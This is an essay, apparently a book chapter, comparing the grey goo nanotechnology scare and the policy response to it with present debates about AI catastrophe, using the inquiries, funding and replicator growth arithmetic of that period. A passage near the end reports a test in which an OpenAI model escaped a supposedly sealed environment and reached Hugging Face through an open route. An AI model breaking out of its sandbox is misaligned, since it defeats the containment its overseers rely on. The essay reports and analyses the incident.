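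The people who built neural networks disagree about the danger of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the alarm. In the dispute over molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, the people with the most relevant laboratory experience, such as Smalley and Moriarty, were mostly skeptics.

Drexler's case shows a problem with discounting views on AI because of where they came from. He first described grey goo, and he has long had ties to AI. In his conference talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) mentioned that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had chaired his doctoral committee. Yet he disputes the standard picture of an AI takeover. If a failed nanotechnology forecast disqualified people from judging AI, skeptics would lose Drexler's support too.

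In the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind that pursues its own goals. He argued that this picture came from an idealized model of human decision makers, but that many real AI systems are quite unlike minds. He preferred to start from how people produce AI, and set out the steps in his workshop slides from that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). Developers build AI systems to perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI systems can increasingly take it over and help to produce better AI systems. This is recursive self-improvement, but it takes place across a whole industry rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself. The result is a growing collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. Together they could do whatever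 people want from a general intelligence, without any single system that has its own ambitions.

In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix replaced the runaway replicator with a factory that people would run, and here Drexler replaces a self-directed mind with services that people would direct. In each case he grants that the dangerous machine may be possible but expects people to have little need for it. With AI, the evidence so far about what people choose to build is mixed. Companies sell AI as a service, but they have put much of their effort into general-purpose models, which they now use as agents that pursue a goal over many steps.

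Drexler looked back on his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought its abstract model fit reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. His more recent work continues in the same direction. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admirer's guide, he expects coordinated groups of small models to beat large ones at narrow tasks, which might bring superintelligence sooner but also make it safer.

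Drexler is not complacent about AI, however. In a 2025 essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", he argued that the uncertainties of military AI are so great that countries would be more secure if they cooperated.

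## What the fear changed in laws, inquiries and research

Governments acted on the grey goo warning. Within four years of Joy's essay, Britain had begun an inquiry into nanotechnology, the US Congress had passed a law that mentioned self-replicating machines, and toxicologists and social scientists were receiving public money to study the field. These actions are one reply to the precedent argument, which treats grey goo as an alarm that came to nothing. Another reply is that nobody has tested the warning.

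Anyone who makes this second reply has to show that fear of replicators was the cause, because two other worries at the time could each have led to most of the same inquiries and budgets. Toxicologists were finding that some very small particles harmed laboratory animals. Scientists, companies and officials also remembered how the public had turned against genetically modified (GM) food, and feared that nanotechnology would be next.

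### The British inquiry

On April 27, 2003, Scotland on Sunday reported that Prince Charles feared science could kill life on earth, and within two days the Guardian wrote about his "grey goo nightmare". Joe Kaplinsky's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a scornful commentary in the online magazine spiked, recounts that the prince had let his private concern be known and had summoned advisers to his home at Highgrove. Mark Welland, a professor of nanotechnology at Cambridge, thought the grey goo scenario was about as viable as time travel.

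That June the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field. A member of their working group wrote in Physics World that the study would cover health, safety, environmental, social and ethical questions.

The order of events suggests that the headlines helped. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group that campaigns against corporate power, went further, claiming that Sainsbury had already declared that nanotechnology raised no such issues and that he wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists pronounce the technology safe. This is weak evidence of his motives, since it comes from an opponent. The national debate about GM crops gave the government another reason to be nervous that summer. According to Kaplinsky, environmental groups had spent the previous year telling people that nanotechnology was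 "the next GM".

The two academies published their report on July 29, 2004. They discussed grey goo briefly, mostly in an annex. They said they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. They were mainly concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which the Royal Society described as one small area of the field. They called for immediate research into the particles' effects on health and the environment, and for rules to control people's exposure.

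They also asked for studies of products from manufacture to disposal, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American nanotechnology program. A coating that saves energy in use, for example, might take more energy to make and dispose of than it saves. In its first response, the British government accepted that more research was necessary but laid out no plans for it. In December 2005 it followed with a report on what scientists did and did not know about the risks of nanoparticles.

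By then Prince Charles, too, was focused on risks other than grey goo. *When small is not always beautiful* (2004) reports that in a July 2004 newspaper article he warned that nanotechnology without proper supervision could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, the morning sickness drug that caused birth defects. He also wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would multiply and devour the planet.

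Fear of grey goo probably helped to bring about the British inquiry but had almost no influence on its advice. Grey goo also did not preoccupy members of the public who had time to learn about nanotechnology. In an exercise called Nanojury UK, 20 people heard briefings on the subject and reported back after several months. Their four recommendations were about funding for medicines, support for technologies that bring jobs, clearer communication by scientists, and labels on products that contain manufactured nanoparticles.

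### What Congress asked

The path from Joy's essay to legislation is easier to trace in the United States. In spring 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on what nanotechnology might do to society. The background paper for the hearing cited the essay and its prospect of intelligent, self-replicating robots. It noted that many experts considered this science fiction, but credited Joy with energizing the debate about rapid technological change. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and Ray Kurzweil testified.

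The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law in December. It was mainly a spending law, authorizing about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. But Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to do a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies to keep its development responsible. The list of subjects for the study starts with "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release in natural environments, followed by encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. In another clause, Congress told the managers of the national program to consider the ethics of using nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

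These clauses are the best evidence that the scare changed anything. Someone worried about carbon nanotubes in the lungs would not have asked for a study of self-replicating machines. The dispute over GM food may have influenced the wording, because regulators were used to considering the release of modified organisms into the wild, but it does not explain why Congress asked about superhuman AI. Joy, Kurzweil and Drexler's supporters had been raising these subjects, and some of them had just spoken to the committee.

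The clauses also restricted no research and required no permits. Congress even avoided the question of whether anyone could build the machines. According to *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), a blog post sympathetic to Drexler's program, the House originally wanted a "Study on molecular manufacturing" to find out whether such manufacturing was technically feasible. The idea met strong opposition. The final law instead called for a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without any machine to place them. Chemists already knew that this worked, at least for simple things.

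Congress ended up asking what to do about replicators but not whether Drexler's technology was possible. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) warned that the country might now be taken by surprise and urged readers to lobby for the original study.

### What the National Research Council answered

The council appointed a committee, which held a workshop on responsible development in March 2005 and published its conclusions in 2006. The committee's chapter on the subject contains no findings about self-replicating machines or AI. The committee wrote that ethical and social concerns had not been central to its deliberations, and that ethical questions specific to nanotechnology were not yet clear.

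The inquiries concentrated on toxicity, for which there was some evidence. In two studies from 2004, researchers put single-walled carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats. Each team concluded that the nanotubes were toxic in a way that carbon black, a soot-like powder, was not. Such studies were still rare. The National Research Council counted about 100 publications on other very fine particles for each one on the toxicity of engineered nanomaterials, and it warned that results for one kind of particle might not apply to the other. Its committee found that nobody could yet say how dangerous engineered nanomaterials were. It recommended more research and, in the meantime, some precautions to protect workers, the public and the environment.

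The workshop had covered a wider range of subjects. George Khushf, a bioethicist at the University of South Carolina, discussed plans for high-speed links between brains and machines and asked whether anyone had thought hard enough about them. Rosalyn Berne of the University of Virginia said 26 to 32 percent of federal nanotechnology money went to the military and asked what kinds of weapons a country ought to develop. But other speakers gave the committee little reason to think the public wanted an answer about replicators. Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, confirmed that self-replicating robots worried people least, and Jane Macoubrie reported that people in her discussion groups based their concerns mostly on experience.

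The committee's silence meant that the part of the law that owed most to grey goo produced no conclusion about it. The most likely explanation is that the committee had no replicators to study. Toxicologists can put nanotubes into mice and observe the effects, but a committee asked in 2005 about the release of replicators could only have speculated.

The committee went beyond what Congress had asked on feasibility by considering, along with self-assembly, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. The committee left that question open, but the National Research Council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the abstract designs. The Foresight Institute was pleased and titled its summary *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. According to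 *Molecular manufacturing*, even this recommendation "smacks of heresy in some circles".

### Guidelines and a proposed moratorium

The only measure aimed specifically at replicators came from people who hoped Drexler's technology would succeed. The Foresight Institute started drafting safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology at a workshop in February 1999. The first principle in the June 2000 draft is that artificial replicators must be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under other principles, designers should avoid replicating systems that could evolve, and should make any replicating systems traceable and limit their spread.

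The institute issued a further draft in 2006, by which time Drexler and his colleagues preferred factories to swarms.

Fear of grey goo clearly produced these guidelines, but it came from Drexler's 1986 description rather than Joy's essay, since drafting began more than a year before the essay appeared. An obvious model is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists wrote voluntary safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Those biologists could already do the experiments that worried them, but nobody in 1999 could build a replicator, so the nanotechnology guidelines had nothing to apply to. Nobody was waiting for guidelines before trying to build one, either. The guidelines may be sensible, but they had no legal force.

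The most radical proposal of the period, a moratorium on engineered nanomaterials, had much less to do with replicators than its reputation suggests. The ETC Group set out its case against the new technologies in *The Big Down* (2003). The report gave paints, catalysts and parts of disk drives as examples of nanotechnology already in use, but it also raised the problem of grey goo and reminded doubters that people had once dismissed biotechnology as hype too. Kaplinsky complained that the group lumped present-day science together with futuristic scare stories. The moratorium would have kept products such as the new sun creams off the market, but it would not have affected replicators because none existed.

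Greenpeace later called for a halt to research until scientists understood the hazards better and laboratories had controls in place. *It's a Smaller World*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, said that fear of grey goo, shared by Prince Charles, had led to such calls for a ban. It also pointed out that no government-funded research at the time was going into assemblers. If so, a ban prompted by that fear would have stopped other nanotechnology research but no government-funded work on assemblers.

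No government adopted a general moratorium, but the proposal alarmed people who wanted nanotechnology to go ahead. The bioethicists Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (a Toronto physician, not the philosopher of the same name) called it a wake-up call. In a 2003 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, they argued that the only way to avoid a moratorium was to close the gap between the science and the ethics immediately. Their paper shows that even a failed proposal could increase the demand for research on ethics, and that this demand came partly from people who wanted to protect the technology.

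### Money for studying the effects

By 2005 the federal government was spending money to meet that demand. Clayton Teague, who directed the office that coordinated the American program, told the National Research Council's workshop that 11 federal agencies had allocated $38.5 million to research on health, safety and the environment. Another $42.6 million was for research on ethical and legal questions and for communicating with the public. The two sums made up 8 percent of federal spending on nanotechnology.

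Critics wanted more money spent on safety research. Richard Denison of the campaign group Environmental Defense said that until recently the government had spent $10 million or less a year, out of about $1 billion, on studies of risk. He asked for at least $100 million a year.

The National Science Foundation also funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a national network of science museums to explain nanotechnology to visitors. Congress was responsible for some of this, because its 2003 law had called for research on societal concerns and for public discussions such as citizens' panels.

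It is hard to say how much of the money was due to grey goo. Teague said that the program's planners had considered its effects on society from the beginning. Munshi and colleagues' account of the National Science Foundation's workshop in September 2000 gives this some support, since participants recommended including social scientists right away. But the workshop came five months after Joy's essay, and Denison's figures suggest that the early interest in risk received little funding. Spending on risk rose around 2004 and 2005, soon after the grey goo headlines, the call for a moratorium and the first worrying results about nanotubes, so the dates alone can't show how much grey goo contributed.

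The $38.5 million went to research on subjects such as the toxicity of nanotubes and the movement of nanoparticles through soil, water and the body. The government's toxicology program had begun studying nanotubes, quantum dots and titanium dioxide particles in October 2003, before Congress passed the law. Toxicologists had their own reasons for this work, and it would probably have gone ahead even if nobody had heard of grey goo.

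Fear of grey goo more plausibly explains some of the other $42.6 million, but only indirectly. At the 2005 workshop Kristen Kulinowski, a chemist at Rice University, said that many scientists feared a repeat of GM food, in which enthusiasm would give way to a backlash. She called this the "wow-to-yuck" trajectory, and her center wanted to avoid it by involving the public early. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), the sociologist Arie Rip called this attitude "nanophobia-phobia", the fear among nanotechnologists that the public is afraid of nanotechnology. News stories about grey goo looked to such people like the start of a backlash, although surveys found that few members of the public were afraid of grey goo.

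Grey goo was therefore one cause of the societal research, though GM food was probably a larger one. In the title of their 2006 paper, *Too Little, Too Late?*, the science policy scholars Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz raised doubts about whether the research influenced the technology. Both worked at Arizona State University, home of one of the new centers, so they were not hostile to the research.

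### The exclusion of Drexler's program

The scare may also have hurt the people who first described the danger. The historian Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013) describes how Drexler's popular writing helped create excitement about nanotechnology, and how the scientists and officials who later built the national program distanced themselves from him. Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) treats the episode as a contest over whose picture of the future would define the field. Drexler lost that contest, and government money went to mainstream nanotechnology.

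The fate of the feasibility study is the best clue that fear was part of the reason. Scientists who simply thought molecular manufacturing was impossible had little to lose from a study, which would presumably have supported their view. Strong opposition to even studying the question makes more sense if people were worried about whom they would be associated with. Munshi and colleagues also noticed scientists warning against hype, possibly to avert a public backlash that would threaten their funding.

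The scare can't explain why federal agencies first wanted a broad program, because they began discussing a joint program in 1996 and had a draft plan by August 1999, eight months before Joy's essay. A broad program also suited the many chemists and materials scientists who hoped for a share of the budget.

Scientists' disbelief in Drexler's machines probably explains most of the missing research, and fear probably explains some of the hostility. If chemists had found Drexler's designs convincing, some of them would have pursued the work despite the bad publicity, as geneticists did with GM crops. But the fear of grey goo made it risky for scientists to show even mild interest in the subject, and that may have delayed some cheap, informative experiments.

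### Two lessons for AI

People have drawn opposite lessons for AI from this history. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, drew the hopeful one in a 2023 article on AI for The Conversation. They argue that nanotechnology avoided the troubles of GM food because outsiders were involved early, and they want AI developers to follow that example. On this view, a frightening story can be useful even if it is wrong, because it gets officials to pay attention before a technology is widespread.

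Maynard worked at the federal institute for occupational safety, spoke at the 2005 workshop, and later advised a Washington project on the oversight of nanotechnology. He knows the history well, but he also has reason to think the effort was worthwhile. Good evidence shows that the effort took place, but there is much less evidence that it prevented a backlash. People rarely turn against something they have hardly heard of, so indifference may have done more than good governance to prevent one.

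The hopeful lesson also overstates what the fear of grey goo achieved. The fear helped to start an inquiry in Britain and put a few clauses into an American law, but in both countries the experts then set replicators aside and did useful work on particles. This suggests that an alarm about a remote danger can lead to oversight of a nearer one, which is a weaker claim than saying it leads to oversight of the remote danger itself.

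The gloomier lesson is that fear makes scientists defensive. Drexler believes that the grey goo story held back research on molecular manufacturing, and the opposition to a feasibility study is some evidence for this. If AI followed the same course, researchers afraid of losing public support might dismiss talk of extinction without examining it, and official reviews might cover only the hazards that are easiest to measure. The National Research Council's treatment of replicators is an example, but this choice can be reasonable, because in 2006 workers were already breathing nanoparticles and nobody was in danger from replicators.

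Neither lesson shows that the response to the scare prevented a catastrophe. Evidence for that would be a project that was likely to produce a dangerous replicator until a law, an inquiry or a guideline stopped it or made it safer, and nobody has identified one. The chemistry was difficult regardless of Joy's essay, the British academies found no interest in building such machines, and Congress did not forbid anyone to try.

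The best remaining argument that the fear prevented runaway replicators is that it took away funding from Drexler's program. But the program might well have failed even with the money, and it could have succeeded without anyone building such a replicator.

There was no production of grey goo to stop, and there is nothing to measure now. The warning about CFCs and the ozone layer was different, because factories were already producing the gases when scientists raised the alarm. Governments later agreed to phase them out, and scientists have since measured their levels falling in the atmosphere.

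## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Even if the fear of grey goo prevented nothing, it may have done harm by taking up the time of journalists, ethicists and officials who could have been dealing with more immediate problems. Skeptics now make the same complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe. Their distraction argument has three premises: attention and money are limited, talk of catastrophe uses up some of both, and present harms get less of both as a result.

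The claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms needs evidence, because a frightening story can help increase the total attention a technology receives, even though each legislator's time is limited. The argument also depends on a judgment about how much each risk matters. If AI really had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, it would be sensible to move some attention from deepfakes to extinction.

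### Drexler's complaint

When Drexler called grey goo an obsolete distraction in June 2004, he also explained why he had described it. In 1986 he had feared that people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore its dangers. He therefore sketched a worst case, expecting it to cause some discomfort. He did not expect swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the technology, or researchers in other fields to wrongly deny his original ideas because they were anxious to keep their own work from being associated with grey goo.

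When people asked him what he would do differently, he said he still thought leaving out the risks would have been irresponsible, but he would have picked a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have started describing desktop factories sooner.

Drexler complained that an unlikely future danger was drawing attention away from a more likely one, which does not quite fit the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He wanted people to discuss research strategy and what competing powers might do with molecular manufacturing, which did not exist at the time.

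### Nordmann on speculative ethics

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected more generally to arguments that start with "if this technology becomes possible" and then treat that possibility as a problem that demands attention now. Someone might argue, for example, that if research could make people immortal, opposing it would be like murder. Listeners may then feel obliged to support the research, however unlikely it is to work. Nordmann's main target was talk of human enhancement, but he included molecular manufacturing among his examples. He called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that should not be wasted on incredible futures.

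He did not object to worrying about the future in itself. He wrote that people first satisfied themselves that global warming was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He also accepted that the toxicity of nanoparticles was a real problem.

Two years later, the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) gave examples of what ethicists were missing. Many were interested in devices that might read people's thoughts, but they mostly overlooked advances in deep-brain stimulation, which can help patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. Defenders of speculative ethics said that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this argument ignores the other work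 ethicists could have done with the time.

That is a fair reply, but the amount of ethical concern was less fixed than Nordmann's phrase suggests. In 2003 bioethicists complained of a shortage of serious work on the subject, and six years later a small field had formed around it. Some of the people who wrote about mind reading might never have written about deep-brain stimulation anyway.

It is also hard to know in advance which futures are incredible. One of Nordmann's examples was Nick Bostrom's argument that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years, since nobody could safely assume it would not arrive by 2050. Nordmann thought this gave far too much weight to something merely because nobody could rule it out, and he compared the tactic to those of creationists. After the progress of the past few years, Bostrom's advice looks good. Following Nordmann's rule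 would have saved ethicists time on grey goo, but it would also have meant ignoring advanced AI.

### Whether toxicology lost or gained

If talk of grey goo crowded out work on any present harm, it was most likely research on whether nanoparticles are toxic. But such research hardly existed when the scare began. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* quotes Vicki Colvin, a Rice University nanotechnologist, who said in 2002 that her team had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year. By then, two years of talk about grey goo had evidently neither prompted such studies nor displaced any.

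*Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology*, a chapter by Rip and van Amerom in *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010), gives the most detailed account of what happened next. In January 2002 Munich Re, which insures other insurers, raised general concerns about nanotechnology and got very little response. When the ETC Group proposed a halt to the production of new nanomaterials, promoters of the technology at first denied that there were any risks. In July 2003, a few months after the grey goo headlines, Greenpeace UK released a report that did not call for a moratorium, but a spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, still called it "industrial terrorism".

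Attitudes then changed quickly. In May 2004 a report from another reinsurer, Swiss Re, compared the risks of nanotubes to those of asbestos. The report drew a worldwide response, and research into the risks of nanoparticles became fully respectable. That October, representatives of the NanoBusiness Alliance joined a new council for assessing and reducing those risks.

Rip and van Amerom suggest that the ETC Group and Prince Charles may have used grey goo to draw attention to nanotechnology's risks in general, and stopped in 2004 because they no longer needed it. If so, talk of an imaginary danger helped put the real risks on the agenda. The dates fit, but the first worrying results from animal studies and the comparison with asbestos would have alarmed insurers and officials anyway.

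There is less evidence that toxicology lost funding, since research on grey goo was not competing for the money. Rip and van Amerom note that the American government's programs on the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology did not study the dangers of molecular manufacturing. According to the National Academies, the separate safety budget was for the risks of exposure to nanomaterials and devices.

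The association with grey goo may have made concerns about toxicity easier to dismiss, but any resulting delay in addressing them was short. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, responded to the Greenpeace report by saying there would always be "people on the extreme", but by 2005 he was calling for more money to research the risks.

### Ball's case against the AI alarm

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Philip Ball wrote two articles in response to the publicity.

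In the first, from September, Ball called for urgent AI legislation to address fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who has pointed out that claims about existential threats may, intentionally or not, create a convenient smokescreen for the real dangers. Ball thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, so his argument doesn't depend on bad faith.

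Ball also argued that these stories misplaced the blame. During a test, an OpenAI model escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and got into Hugging Face, a data platform. Many news reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards were off and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In his October article, Ball argued that the AI industry had set the terms of the whole debate, helped by a political culture ill-equipped to criticize technologists.

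The escape illustrates misplaced blame well, but it is a poor example of talk of catastrophe distracting from present harms. It was a security failure that had already happened, and Coxon brought it up when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction. People who fear an AI takeover and people who only want companies to be more careful can both demand better security.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) also calls for attention to present harms, and adds that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. This serious charge applies at least as much to salesmen who exaggerate what AI can do as to people who warn of disaster.

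### Testing the premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues considered four ways in which talk of extinction might draw attention from present harms. It might feed hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion toward the future, or lead politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. In each case they asked whether the effect was real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it reduced attention to present harms.

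They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long been prominent in policy debates, and they usually played risks down. Companies still responded to present embarrassments, as Google did when it took an image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

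The California example is the most useful because legislators have limited time, and there bills on present harms became law while the bill on catastrophic risk was vetoed. But it comes from one state, and nobody knows what else the legislature might have passed if it had not spent time on the vetoed bill. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 review that found public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. This does not rule out distraction either, because interest might otherwise have grown faster.

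They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so they are not entirely neutral. Their evidence also predates the alarm that Ball was writing about.

### What headlines do to readers

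The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

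Participants saw five headlines, each with a short text, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

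The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
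| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

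The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the lower impact rating in the second study supports the distraction argument. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. All groups in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

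This is good evidence that readers who become frightened of extinction don't stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the first premise, because a rating scale doesn't make anyone divide limited attention. A participant can give every danger a ten, but a funder can't give the same million dollars to two projects. The experiments also tested one brief exposure rather than years of news coverage.

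They also did not test legislators, funders or editors, who decide which problems get time and money. If an editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about fraud, readers miss the fraud story, even if they would have cared about it just as much. The 2004 nanotechnology survey came closer to measuring scarce attention because it made people pick the most important risk. More respondents chose nanoparticles than nanobots, but they were also members of the public.

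### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on why

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) worried that the quarrel between people focused on near-term and long-term AI risks could itself do damage, because politicians who hear two groups competing for their attention may treat both as mere interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning. They thought the 2003 dispute between Drexler and Smalley entrenched a caricature of the field, and that a divided community missed a chance to get politicians more involved in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, they wrote, scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972.

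The comparison with nanotechnology is loose. Drexler and Smalley were arguing about whether a machine could work, not about whether to put present harms before future ones. Politicians were also engaged with the subject, since the United States enacted its nanotechnology law within weeks of the exchange.

Stix and Maas's proposal doesn't depend on the comparison, however. They recommend what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit cases where action is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. For AI, Stix and Maas suggest norms for research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, and measures against disinformation, which makes it harder for a society to tell what is true and so to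 deal with either election fraud or a dangerous AI.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It could also produce only a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to specify measures, such as certifying products that pass particular safety tests.

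In 2004, companies, officials and campaigners in the nanotechnology field all came to support research on nanoparticles. The New Atlantis calls safety "low-hanging fruit" for such a coalition. But its members set grey goo aside as they reached this agreement, which did nothing for people like Drexler who were worried about molecular weapons. Similarly, a coalition that agreed only on deepfakes would do little for people who fear an AI catastrophe, as would a law that applied only to superintelligence for victims of AI fraud. Stricter security for tests like the one at OpenAI would be a better place to start, since both groups have reason to want it.

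## Where AI resembles grey goo and where it differs

The precedent argument holds only if AI resembles grey goo in the respects that matter. The first similarity people notice is runaway growth. Replicators would build more replicators, and AI systems have begun to help build better AI systems. A process that uses its own output to grow can go from negligible to overwhelming very quickly unless something stops it. Much of the disagreement about both technologies is over what would stop this growth, and when.

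### Drexler's arithmetic

In 1986 Drexler estimated how fast a replicator might multiply. His hypothetical machine had several assembler arms of about a million atoms each, an instruction tape and reader, and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The parts came to less than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to allow a wide margin for error. Working at a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

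If a replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds and every copy does the same, there will be 2³⁶ replicators, or more than 68 billion, after ten hours. If only the first replicator made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

The same reasoning gives the time they would need to match the mass of the Earth. If all the atoms are carbon, a billion of them weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. The number of doublings, n, is then:

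2ⁿ = (6 × 10²⁴) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁷) = 3 × 10⁴¹, so n ≈ 138

138 doublings at 1,000 seconds each take about 38 hours, which fits Drexler's statement that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes unlimited raw material. Drexler imagined the replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he ended the passage by noting that the bottle would have run dry long before the replicators outweighed the Sun and all the planets. Retellings sometimes omit this caveat. CMStewart (2012), in *Our Grey Goo Future*, ends the quotation just before it.

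### What would slow a replicator

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) was the first serious attempt to work out the limits. He put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which about 23 percent is carbon. Replicators made mostly of carbon could therefore turn at most about 23 percent of living matter into copies of themselves, leaving the rest as lifeless sludge.

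Drexler's replicator would reach that ceiling after about 106 doublings, or 29 hours. The limited food supply would therefore prevent replicators from converting the whole planet, but it would not protect the biosphere. Freitas also considered a smaller machine of 70 million atoms that copied itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed it, it could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

Distance is much better protection against a laboratory accident than against an attack. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

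Some of a replicator's ingredients would also be scarce. The designs Freitas examined were up to 8 percent sulfur by weight, but the human body is about 0.2 percent sulfur. A replicator that had to collect its sulfur from living things might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. A designer could probably reduce such shortages by choosing other materials.

The tightest limit in Freitas's analysis is heat. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so the temperature that the replicators can tolerate determines how fast they can work. For the last doubling, the shortest possible time is:

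t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat that the replicators give off during that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, and S is the heat arriving from the Sun. σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates.

Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules. If the replicators kept the warming to about 4°C, consuming the biosphere would take around 20 months. If they let the average temperature rise to 27°C, they would have to slow down after converting only 0.001 percent of living matter. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months, instead of half an hour at full speed. Even if the planet reached the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take more than 11 days.

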